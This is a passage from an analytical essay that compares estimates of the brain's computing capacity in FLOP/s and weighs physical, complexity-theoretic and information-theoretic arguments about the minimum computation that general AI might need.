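Moravec avoided most of these questions by asking what a piece of the nervous system accomplishes. He chose the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs were already doing similar work. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and he assumed that each fibre signals whether there is an edge or movement in one small patch of the image. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so making a million detections ten times a second took 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so if the rest of the brain computes at the same rate per unit of volume, the whole brain's computing is equivalent to about 10^14 instructions per second.

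The last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain by volume, is the weakest. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which has something like 10^8, so scaling by neurons instead would give 10^12. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle did a similar calculation in 1989 and got 10^12 to 10^14. There is also no strong reason to think that a cubic millimetre of retina does the same amount of computing as a cubic millimetre of cortex. Most retinal neurons communicate by smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, and the cortex supports abilities that the retina does not, such as learning languages and planning journeys.

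Moravec's list of what the retina does may also be too short. Researchers have since trained deep neural networks to predict how the retina's output cells respond to images and films. Estimates of the brain's computation scaled up from some of these networks are higher than his, though Carlsmith treats these estimates as very weak evidence. Matching the recorded cells more closely requires a more elaborate program, but the researchers wanted accurate predictions and did not try to find the smallest program that could make them.

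One can make the same kind of estimate for the visual cortex, using programs that recognise objects in photographs. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP per image, or 10^11 FLOP/s at ten images a second. If it did the work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain's work would take 10^13 FLOP/s, and if it did the work of 0.1%, 10^14 FLOP/s. But the visual cortex does much more than name objects, and nobody knows exactly what else it does or how much computation to add for it. If the classifier does only a thousandth of what that part of the brain does, the estimates rise to 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith takes such calculations as weak evidence that his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not much too low.

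Kurzweil estimated how much the whole brain computes by scaling up from other parts of it. A simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 per second for a brain of 10^11 neurons. Scaling up from a program that locates the sources of sounds gave him 10^14 per second.

One advantage of the functional method is that it could show whether a task can be done with less computation than the brain's method needs. Moravec's figure is the amount of computation used by a program that engineers wrote without copying the retina's cells. If such a program did everything the retina does with less computation than a model of the cells, it would show that the retina's method doesn't use the least computation possible. Nobody has shown that a program does everything the retina does, so the estimates can't yet settle the question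 even for the retina.

Based on this evidence, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough. He also gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. The probability he gives to requirements between those two figures could be 40% or more if he thinks the lower figure is only slightly more likely than not to be enough. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers, and that he is not a neuroscientist.

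### How some people get to 10^21

Carlsmith noticed that experts start from different defaults. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for evidence that it needs more detail. Others start with the full biological complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that any particular detail can be left out. The available evidence rarely satisfies either group, so their conclusions depend largely on where they started.

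In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make two large upward adjustments. They add three orders of magnitude because they think individual neurons are much more complex than the simple model allows, and two more for how often neurons compute. Applied to 10^15 FLOP/s, the first adjustment gives 10^18 and both together give 10^20, the bottom of their range of 10^20 to 10^21.

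The second adjustment accounts for what a neuron does between incoming spikes. Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens at most about once a second on average. The neuron may be doing something useful in between, since its voltage keeps changing and not firing is also an output. If it processes its inputs a hundred times a second, counting once a second underestimates its computation by a factor of a hundred. But when no spikes arrive, the voltage decays predictably, so a program can calculate the result in one step at the next spike. The factor of a hundred is right only if the activity between spikes is too complicated for such shortcuts.

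Much of the case for the first adjustment concerns dendrites. In the simple model, they are passive wires that carry signals to the cell body, where the neuron adds them up. In a real neuron, several synapses that are active close together on one branch can trigger a local electrical event much larger than the sum of their separate effects, so the branch does some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Kurzweil allowed for this in 2005 by assuming 1,000 calculations for each spike through a synapse, which gave him an upper bound of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating a particular person's brain.

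Other estimates are at least as high, for different reasons. Some count interactions between proteins, or computation in the microtubules that act as the cell's scaffolding, and come to about 10^21. Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled a workshop on brain emulation, and the consensus fell between 10^18 FLOP/s, for a network of spiking neurons, and 10^25, for a model that includes the cell's metabolism. The participants wanted to copy brains, which may take more detail than matching what brains can do.

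### Imitating one neuron

Researchers can test whether neurons are complicated by training an artificial network to imitate one. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London did this with a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. Pyramidal cells are the most common type of neuron in the cortex, and those in layer 5 are among the largest.

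The team used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron rather than recordings from a living cell, because nobody can control or measure all of a living neuron's inputs at once. The simulation had the branching shape of a real cell and thousands of equations for the currents in its membrane. The team sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated dendrites and recorded the voltage in the cell body and the spikes that came out. The artificial network received the same input spikes and had to predict, for every millisecond, the voltage and whether the cell fired.

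The researchers began with a much easier target, an integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit, one artificial neuron between input and output, imitated it almost perfectly. Ordinary fully connected networks failed to imitate the layer 5 cell. A good fit required a temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns across a stretch of recent time, with seven layers of 128 units, or 896 artificial units for one biological neuron. ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, puts the number at 600 to 900 in its own account of the work, *In the Spotlight*.

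The network explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. For spikes, its AUC was 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A score this high still leaves room for errors because spikes are rare. If the threshold for predicting a spike gave a false alarm in only 0.2% of milliseconds, the network would still predict about two false spikes every second, in a cell that may fire only a few times a second.

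Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that respond more strongly when the surrounding membrane is already active. These receptors produce the large local events in the dendrites. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed them from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The amount of computation a network needs depends on its connections, not on how many units it has. Using about a thousand artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron therefore does not imply that estimates based on simple neurons should go up by a factor of a thousand. This network had about 10 million adjustable parameters. If each is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating one neuron takes about 2×10^10 FLOP/s, and imitating 10^11 of them takes about 2×10^21. By that calculation, even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate is slightly too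 low.

### A smaller network for the same neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, fitted the same data with a far smaller model. They suspected that the convolutional network was large because its design suited the task badly. The network has no running memory, so it has to reconstruct the cell's state from a window of past inputs. A real neuron carries its state forward in its voltage and chemical concentrations, which fade over time.

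Their model, the ELM neuron, similarly keeps a small set of numbers that decay at different speeds, and a small neural network updates them every millisecond from the incoming spikes. It passed the earlier work's accuracy threshold of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters, while an LSTM, a standard type of network with memory, needed about 266,000. Neighbouring synapses usually sit on the same branch of the cell, so the team then had the model first add up the inputs along each branch, which reduced it to 8,104 parameters. A version with 5,329 still scored above 0.9915.

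In about three years, the smallest published network known to imitate this cell shrank by a factor of more than a thousand, from about 10 million parameters to fewer than 10,000. The simulated cell and the standard of accuracy stayed the same, but the modellers better understood how to imitate the cell.

Let C be the least computation that any program needs to imitate this cell to that accuracy. The first network showed that C is at most about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. The 8,104-parameter ELM neuron lowered this upper bound to roughly 2×10^7 FLOP/s, again assuming one multiplication and one addition per parameter per millisecond. Neither result establishes how far below the bound C lies. Beniaguev and colleagues tried smaller networks that failed, but they searched only some kinds of network, and the ELM neuron later showed that a small network of another kind could succeed.

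Multiplying the new figure by 10^11 neurons gives about 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, three orders of magnitude below the earlier result but still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Even this estimate is high, because only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex. Most of the others are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a handful of inputs each, which don't need a model as complex as that of a large pyramidal cell. Applying the new figure to the cortex alone gives about 3×10^17 FLOP/s. The experiments on dendrites are therefore a reason to prefer the upper part of Carlsmith's range to the lower part, but they give much less support to 10^21 FLOP/s.

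Imitating a neuron could take more computation than the ELM neuron uses. The simulated cell had 1,278 input channels, while human neurons typically have thousands of synapses. Closer imitation would presumably need a larger model, and Spieler and colleagues point out that the size they found depends on what counts as a good enough fit. A living neuron may also do things that the simulation leaves out, such as learning. But the brain may not use all of the complexity that random input brings out, so a model that reproduces only what the neuron does in the brain might be smaller.

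### Human neurons and rat neurons

In July 2026, several news reports said that single human brain cells are unusually powerful computers. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) said they could perform more complex computations than the cells of other mammals. The study behind these reports, *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and compared human cells only with rat cells. An earlier version is Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues' *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. The team is mostly from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and includes all three researchers who wrote the 2021 study.

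They simulated 24 pyramidal cells, 12 from each species, and trained the same small network, with three layers of 128 units, to imitate each of them. Instead of looking for the network that a cell requires, they kept the network fixed and measured how badly it did. They turned its score into a Functional Complexity Index:

FCI = log10(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / log10(1000 × (1 − 0.9))

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999, an excellent imitation, and 1 when it is 0.9, a poor one. Human cells averaged 0.38, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.994, and rat cells averaged 0.22, which corresponds to about 0.997. The network's shortfall from a perfect score was therefore about twice as large for the human cells.

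Human cells have larger dendritic trees, and total dendritic area was the best single predictor of the index across all 24 cells. Human NMDA receptors also respond more steeply to voltage. When the team gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by a smaller margin.

This is good evidence that human pyramidal cells are harder to imitate than rat ones, at least in simulation. The result is harder to apply to estimates of the brain's computation, because the index measures error and cannot be converted to FLOP/s. Aizenbud and colleagues note that the index's value depends on which network they choose, although the ranking of the cells stayed nearly the same when they tried others. Their simulated dendrites also lacked some of the active ion channels that real ones have, because well-tested models of those channels are scarce.

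The trained networks are public in *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, and each of the human cells has a network that scores above 0.992. That is higher than the seven-layer network scored on the rat cell in the earlier study, though the two tests are not equally hard, partly because of the missing channels. Evidently, a fairly small network can closely approximate a simulated human neuron too. Nobody has yet published a search for the smallest network that can do this for a human cell, as Spieler and colleagues did for the rat cell.

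If someone showed that imitating a human neuron takes ten times as much computation as imitating a rat neuron, estimates of X based on rats would rise tenfold. As with long-term potentiation, a higher X would not by itself mean that a general AI needs more computation.

### A floor with eight orders of magnitude in it

The table lists the main estimates from lowest to highest. Two of them come from the multiplications above, which apply a fitted network to every neuron. Neither team proposed these figures as estimates of the brain's computation.

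| Estimate | Main assumptions | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second, 1 FLOP per spike | 10^13 |
| Moravec | A program that detects edges and movement does the retina's job; scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, central judgement | More likely than not enough, given the right software | 10^15 |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^15 synapses, 1 spike per second, 100 FLOP per spike | 10^17 |
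| Bostrom, upper figure | 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second | 10^17 |
| ELM neuron for every neuron | 8,104 parameters, all used every millisecond | about 10^18 |
| Kurzweil, upper figure | 1,000 calculations per spike, to simulate a particular person | 10^19 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Three orders of magnitude for complex neurons, two for how often they compute | 10^20 to 10^21 |
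| Beniaguev's network for every neuron | About 10 million parameters, all used every millisecond | about 2×10^21 |

The range from 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s spans a factor of 100 million. Carlsmith's $10,000 graphics chip could do 10^14 FLOP/s in 2020. At that price, 10^13 FLOP/s cost $1,000 and 10^21 cost $100 billion. Almost any computer a university department could buy would have met a minimum of 10^13 FLOP/s, but no computer in existence would have met a minimum of 10^21. The $1 billion supercomputer in Carlsmith's comparison fell short of that by a factor of 2,500.

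Such a wide range of estimates also makes it hard to disprove the claim that general AI needs at least as much computing power as a brain. Suppose a company builds a general AI that runs on 10^16 FLOP/s. That would refute the claim if the highest estimates in the table are right, since the machine would use far less than a brain, but not if the lowest are right, since it would use a thousand times as much. A defender of the claim who had not named a figure in advance could choose a low one afterwards.

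Whether a cautious estimate should be high or low depends on what it is for. Many of the largest estimates are high because they are meant to give an amount of computing that would surely be enough to match a brain, so they include details that may or may not matter. A cautious estimate of the minimum should be low, since every unnecessary detail raises the figure above what the brain's own work requires. It is therefore a mistake to use 10^21 FLOP/s as a floor on the grounds that it is the "conservative" estimate. The cautious choice from the table is 10^13 FLOP/s, a tenth of what that $10,000 chip could do in 2020, and even that is a minimum only if no other method can do the brain's work with less computing.

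## What physics, complexity theory and information theory can prove

Some machines have proven limits that hold for every possible design. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of any heat engine running between two given temperatures. Physics, computation theory and information theory all contain limits of this kind, and people have applied limits from each field to brains or AI.

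### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for one bit is

k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (about 1.4×10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Before the erasure, a memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it holds a 0 in either case, so two possible states have become one. By the second law of thermodynamics total disorder cannot fall, so the disorder that the cell loses has to turn up in its surroundings as heat.

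Carlsmith uses the minimum energy needed to erase a bit to put a ceiling on the brain's computation. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvins, each erasure takes at least 3×10^-21 joules. The brain runs on at most 20 watts, enough for at most 7×10^21 erasures per second. This is a high estimate, since some estimates of the brain's power are as low as 10 watts, and perhaps 40% of that power goes to upkeep such as making proteins.

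He then converts erasures into FLOP. A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit answer erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts would allow at most 9×10^20 such operations per second. Real circuits also erase intermediate bits. One of the most efficient designs for an 8-bit digital multiplier erases 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

We can test the method on a machine whose capacity we know. The $10,000 graphics chip in Carlsmith's comparison draws about 300 watts. The same calculation, for 16-bit numbers, gives it a ceiling of about 6×10^21 FLOP/s, tens of millions of times the 10^14 it actually performs. Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with the physicist Jared Kaplan compare using such ceilings to estimating the number of fraudulent votes in an American election from the population of the world. Kaplan still found them useful for answering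 people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes, or that matching it would take a very detailed simulation of its biology.

Even this loose ceiling holds only if the brain's operations resemble a chip's, because the brain might otherwise do a lot of useful work for each bit it erases. Carlsmith illustrates this by adding mortar, which stands for erasures, to his bridge comparison. If each brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds, then 100,000 bricks are enough if the old bridge is made of brick. They may not be enough if it is made of steel, which may need hardly any mortar.

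In principle, a computer could do almost unlimited work despite Landauer's limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information and a computation can avoid most of the erasing. A computation that keeps enough information to run backwards is reversible and erases nothing. A multiplier, for example, becomes reversible if it saves one of its inputs along with the answer. Any program has a reversible version, and as Carlsmith understands it, the extra time and memory required are fairly manageable.

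Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted still expected the brain to erase a great many bits. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that the brain discards most of the detail it takes in through the senses when it reduces it to something simple, such as whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or the right. Kaplan expected roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system, because a system can do little with a single bit before discarding it. Various experts, though not all, thought that matching the brain would take fewer FLOP/s than the brain's maximum number of erasures per second, probably by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith defers to them, although he says that their better arguments concern the brain's hardware and do not rely much on Landauer's principle.

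If they are right, matching what the brain can do would take less than the 10^43 FLOP/s that simulating every molecule might require, and estimates around 10^21 also start to look doubtful. But the calculation gives an upper bound on the compute needed. For a lower bound, someone would have to show separately that general intelligence must erase a certain number of bits per second, which Landauer's formula would then convert into a minimum wattage.

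### Is the brain close to the limit?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky says that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. To fire again after a spike, a neuron must pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane. He says ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's energy supply, may be close to 100% efficient, but it has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve. The biological software for general intelligence is far younger, and he does not expect it to reach even 1% of the theoretical maximum efficiency.

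Cannell reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency*. He says Landauer's minimum, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, applies only to a switch that is wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate is still about 1%, and reliable digital logic needs about 1 electronvolt. He then adds two uses of energy that a simple count of erasures leaves out.

Precision and wiring both require energy. In his view, a synapse performs something like an analog multiplication, with the number of charged particles representing the value. Because individual particles behave randomly, 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 of them, which comes to a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. Signals in ordinary wires and nerve fibres also lose energy along the way, and he puts the minimum for the brain's wiring at another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain runs on about 10 watts,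 so by these estimates its energy efficiency is within roughly a factor of ten of the best possible for its size.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the blogger DaemonicSigil, disputes each of these energy requirements. Storing a reliable bit may take 1 electronvolt, but physics allows a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The analog multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts by Cannell's figures, whereas the theoretical minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts. Moving information need not use any energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and one could recover the energy used to set it moving.

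Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, in which all of the stored energy does turn into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He said that almost nobody is working on reversible computers. The post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* sides with him and finds the appeal to exotic reversible machines unconvincing. DaemonicSigil objected partly to the word "thermodynamic", which makes a judgement about practical engineering sound like a law of nature. That objection seems fair, because a limit that depends on nobody finding a practical superconducting wire is much weaker than Carnot's limit.

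Separating the two limits removes much of the disagreement, because the brain could use half a million times the absolute minimum energy and still be close to the best that anyone can do with leaky wires and noisy parts. Specialists also disagree about how efficient the brain is. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert presumes that evolution has highly optimised the brain's energy use, given how much energy it consumes.

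### Why energy efficiency does not settle the matter

Even if Cannell is entirely right about the hardware, it would not follow that general AI needs as many operations as the brain performs. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine gets from each joule, and the machine can still waste those operations.

Sorting a list shows the difference between efficient hardware and an efficient algorithm. Bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbouring items, can take about 500 billion comparisons to put a million names in order. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, takes about 20 million. A computer as energy-efficient as physics allows would therefore use more energy running bubble sort than a computer 10,000 times less efficient would use running merge sort. The waste is in the algorithm, so examining the first computer's circuits alone would not reveal it.

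The efficiency figures also depend on the disputed estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. At the limit, 20 watts could power 7×10^21 bit erasures per second. If each operation erases one bit, a brain half a million times below the limit performs about 10^16 operations per second, and one that performs 10^14 is 70 million times below it. Cannell supports his figure partly by comparing the brain with graphics chips, which he says perform a similar number of operations on 30 times the power. That comparison also starts from an estimate of how much the brain computes, so it can't be used to check one.

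Cannell and Yudkowsky were arguing about AI self-improvement rather than the minimum computing that general AI requires. Cannell's follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, concerns whether an AI could improve itself from human level to vastly beyond it within days or hours, which depends heavily on how much room is left for better hardware. A minimum in FLOP/s depends instead on how efficient the brain's software is. When commenters pressed Cannell on software, he called his case for the brain's efficiency there "softer and less quantitative" and supported it mainly with his record of predicting the success of deep learning.

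### Fast chips and slow neurons

Yudkowsky makes an argument about operations as well as one about energy. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and most fire far less often. The 100-step rule, a rule of thumb in neuroscience, holds that anything a brain does in the time it takes to perceive something takes no more than about 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps each second.

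A serial machine that performs 1,000 operations one after another each second can imitate a parallel machine that performs 1,000 at once each second. The parallel machine cannot generally imitate the serial one, because a later step may depend on the result of an earlier one. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently skilled builder could produce general intelligence with fewer total operations per second on fast serial hardware than on slow parallel hardware. He considers this too obvious to qualify with "very probably".

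Looking up a name in an alphabetical list of a million shows how working in sequence can reduce the number of comparisons needed. A machine with time for only one step must compare the name with all million entries at once. A machine with time for 20 steps can look at the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat, so it needs only 20 comparisons. A brain has time for 20 steps, so it could manage this task, but some tasks benefit from a chain of thousands or millions of steps.

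Part of the argument is close to a proof. Ignoring the work of fetching data, removing the 100-step limit cannot raise the minimum number of operations, because every program that met the limit is still allowed. But the minimum might stay the same, since some tasks, such as adding a million numbers, take about as many operations in sequence as in parallel. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires that a good part of general intelligence resembles the lookup more than the addition. This is plausible, but he does not show it or say how many operations it would save.

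Cannell objects that serial computing does not scale physically. A purely serial machine ten centimetres square, with parts a nanometre across, could do only a few billion operations per second if it kept fetching data from random places in its memory, because signals cannot travel faster than light. A fully parallel machine of the same size could in the best case do about 10^16 times as many. He thinks the brain's slow clock and vast memory make better use of a fixed energy supply. He estimates that a 2021 graphics chip could do enough operations per second to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run about 1,000 copies of it.

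This is a serious point about building a brain-sized network, and it supports a minimum for memory more than for FLOP/s. A program that needs far fewer operations may not have to read all that memory as often, so the point does not directly answer Yudkowsky.

Cannell also treats the small number of steps as a sign of efficiency. People recognise objects in a tenth of a second to a second, which by his estimate allows between a dozen and a hundred steps, and he infers that the brain's circuits are close to the shortest possible. They may be, but minimising steps can require many more operations. The one-step search through a million names takes 50,000 times as many comparisons as the slower search. A brain that has slow parts and must react quickly could benefit from using extra operations to save steps. Cannell does think there is quite a strong case that the brain is inefficient at tasks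 evolution did not prepare us for, such as multiplying large numbers.

### Dettmers and Fu on the end of scaling

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, makes a different argument against general AI from physical limits. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he complains that people discuss AI as if computation were abstract. A processor has to bring data together before operating on it, and shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic faster than that of moving data. He says designers could easily put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip, but could not supply data quickly enough to make those operations useful.

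He believes that graphics chips stopped improving meaningfully in performance per dollar around 2018, apart from one-off gains such as lower-precision arithmetic, which are running out. He also thinks that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Improving chips used to supply that growth, and without them he expected scaling to continue for only one or perhaps two more years. His definition of AGI is broader than usual because it includes physical work, and he expects robots to remain uneconomic for most tasks that factories have not already automated.

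A week later Dan Fu, who leads the team that writes low-level chip code at Together AI, published a reply. According to the company's summary of the reply, *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs often use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and systems answering users often use less than 10%. With perfect software, the same chips would therefore do about five times as much training, or more than ten times as much work answering users. Fu adds that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware, so they did not yet show what the newest clusters could do. The two men continued the argument in *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), an episode of The MAD Podcast.

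Dettmers and Fu disagree about how much computing the world can supply. If Dettmers is right, supply will level off, but this puts general AI out of reach only if it needs more than that level. His essay doesn't estimate how much computing general AI needs. He says that small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai had reached the frontier without many resources, and that they might build the best model if they found improvements other than scale.

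He applies similar reasoning to people. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks larger brains would make this impossible. He concludes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit. That would help explain why evolution did not make brains bigger, but it has no bearing on whether a smaller brain, organised differently, could do the same work.

### A proof that learning is intractable

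Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues presented a kind of lower bound for AI in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They argue that learning to produce human-like behaviour from data is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³.

In the thought experiment, an engineer has the best possible learning method and a supply of perfect data. Formally, a situation is a string of n bits, and for each situation some of the possible behaviours count as human-like. The engineer can draw as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation with a human-like behaviour. The engineer must use these examples to find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that picks a human-like behaviour more often than random guessing would. The advantage over guessing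 can be small, as long as it does not shrink too fast as n grows.

The proof shows that such a learner could solve a problem already known to be hard. In that problem, you receive examples from an unknown source and must decide whether some short program fits the source perfectly or no short program does better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many in scheduling and logic. Most experts believe that no such methods exist.

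Suppose the engineer's learning method is fast. We can run it on the examples and test the program it produces on fresh ones. That program will beat chance if a perfect short program exists, and won't if none does. The test therefore solves the hard problem quickly, so if no fast method for that problem exists, the fast learner cannot exist either.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied later in 2024 in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. His main objection is that the proof rests on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast learner succeeds on every possible source of examples, including sources that encode very hard mathematical problems. Human behaviour is only one source, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones.

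This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI. The proof does not depend on the behaviour being human. If we replace "human-like behaviours" with "correct labels for photographs", the same steps would show that learning to label photographs is intractable. Yet programs routinely learn to do it, because real photographs do not come from an arbitrary source.

Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. First, it needs a definition of "human-like" precise enough to determine which sources of data count. Second, every real learning system favours some kinds of pattern over others, and may do well if human behaviour contains those patterns. Restricting the theorem to some part of human behaviour would require defining that part and showing that the hard cases occur in it.

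Even a repaired theorem would not give a minimum in FLOP/s. Intractability describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger. An algorithm that takes 2^n nanoseconds is intractable by the usual definition, but it finishes in about a second when n is 30 and in about 40 trillion years when n is 100. Working out which case human-like behaviour is closer to would require the size of the problem and the number of steps at that size, and the theorem gives neither.

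The theorem also concerns the difficulty of finding a program, not running one. In the case where the learner is supposed to succeed, a short program that behaves perfectly already exists, and the learner has to find it. The result therefore applies to training compute, and at most to the practical floor. It also doesn't single out the brain's level of computing. If learning were intractable in a way that mattered at human scale, a machine with a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s would fail too.

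### What a proof of a floor would look like

Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a task needs at least a certain number of steps. A million names can be in any of 1,000,000! orders (the product of all the whole numbers up to a million). A comparison between two names has two possible results, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Any method that sorts by comparing names, including those not yet invented, must therefore make at least log2(1,000,000!) comparisons, or about 18.5 million, to be sure of the right order. Merge sort comes close to that minimum.

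A machine that sorts a million names every second by comparing pairs of names would need at least 18.5 million comparisons per second. The proof works because the task and the permitted operations are exactly defined, and changing either may change the number. The bound does not apply to radix sort, which puts names into bins according to their letters and never compares two names.

Proving a minimum computing requirement for general AI would take the same exactness. "Able to learn and do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do" is clear enough for conversation but too imprecise for a proof. Researchers would have to specify the inputs a general AI receives, the outputs that count as success, how often it may fail and how long it may take. They would then have to prove that no program can meet that specification with fewer than X operations per second. The specification would also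 have to cover every system that people would recognise as a general AI, because a proof about a narrower class wouldn't rule out systems outside it that need less computing.

Christiano suggests starting from a single task, which would make the definition easier. One could specify, for example, recognising objects at a certain speed and accuracy. But nobody has proved that any such task needs anywhere near 10^13 FLOP/s.

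### How much a general learner has to contain

Lower bounds are easier to prove with information theory, but they apply to memory. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved one about prediction in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He measured the complexity of a sequence or a program by the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each next digit. By Legg's definition, it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

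He showed that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. For any predictor, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses, so it gets every digit wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse each guess. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, so a predictor much less complex than n can't learn every sequence of complexity up to n.

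This sets a minimum length for the program, so a very short program cannot learn everything. But a long program can still run with few operations per second. The minimum is also hard to quantify, because people cannot learn every sequence up to some high complexity either, and a general AI needs to handle only the kinds of pattern that occur in the world. Biology suggests that the initial program need not be enormous. The genome has to specify whatever learning ability a newborn inherits, and Carlsmith's report quotes the neuroscientist Anthony Zador as saying that the human genome can encode no more than about a gigabyte.

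An adult's knowledge also takes up space. A system that can reproduce N bits of unpredictable fact must store at least N bits somewhere. Researchers have measured how many bits a language model can store per parameter. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) generated biographies of many invented people, choosing details such as birth date and employer at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. They trained models of different sizes on them and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to exploit, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

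Suppose a general AI had to know 10^10 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, it would need 5 billion parameters, about 20,000 times fewer than the brain's 10^14 synapses. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it would need about 2.8 billion. Both capacities per parameter come from particular networks trained in particular ways, so they support at most a practical minimum. The strict minimum is 10^10 bits, or 1.25 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

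The result in this example depends mostly on the assumed 10^10 bits. If general intelligence required 10^14 bits, the same calculation would give 5×10^13 parameters, about half as many as the brain has synapses. The experiments also measured only facts, but a general AI needs skills such as reasoning and planning, and nobody knows how to measure the size of those skills in bits. A small figure for factual knowledge shows that facts alone do not require a brain-scale number of parameters, but it does not show how many the skills require.

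Turning parameters into FLOP/s takes a further assumption about how often the system uses them. If a network produces ten word-pieces per second and, for each one, does one multiplication and one addition with each of its 5 billion parameters, it performs 10^11 FLOP/s. This is a hundredth of the lowest estimate for the brain. But a program does not have to use all its stored information for every word-piece, so this figure is not a minimum.

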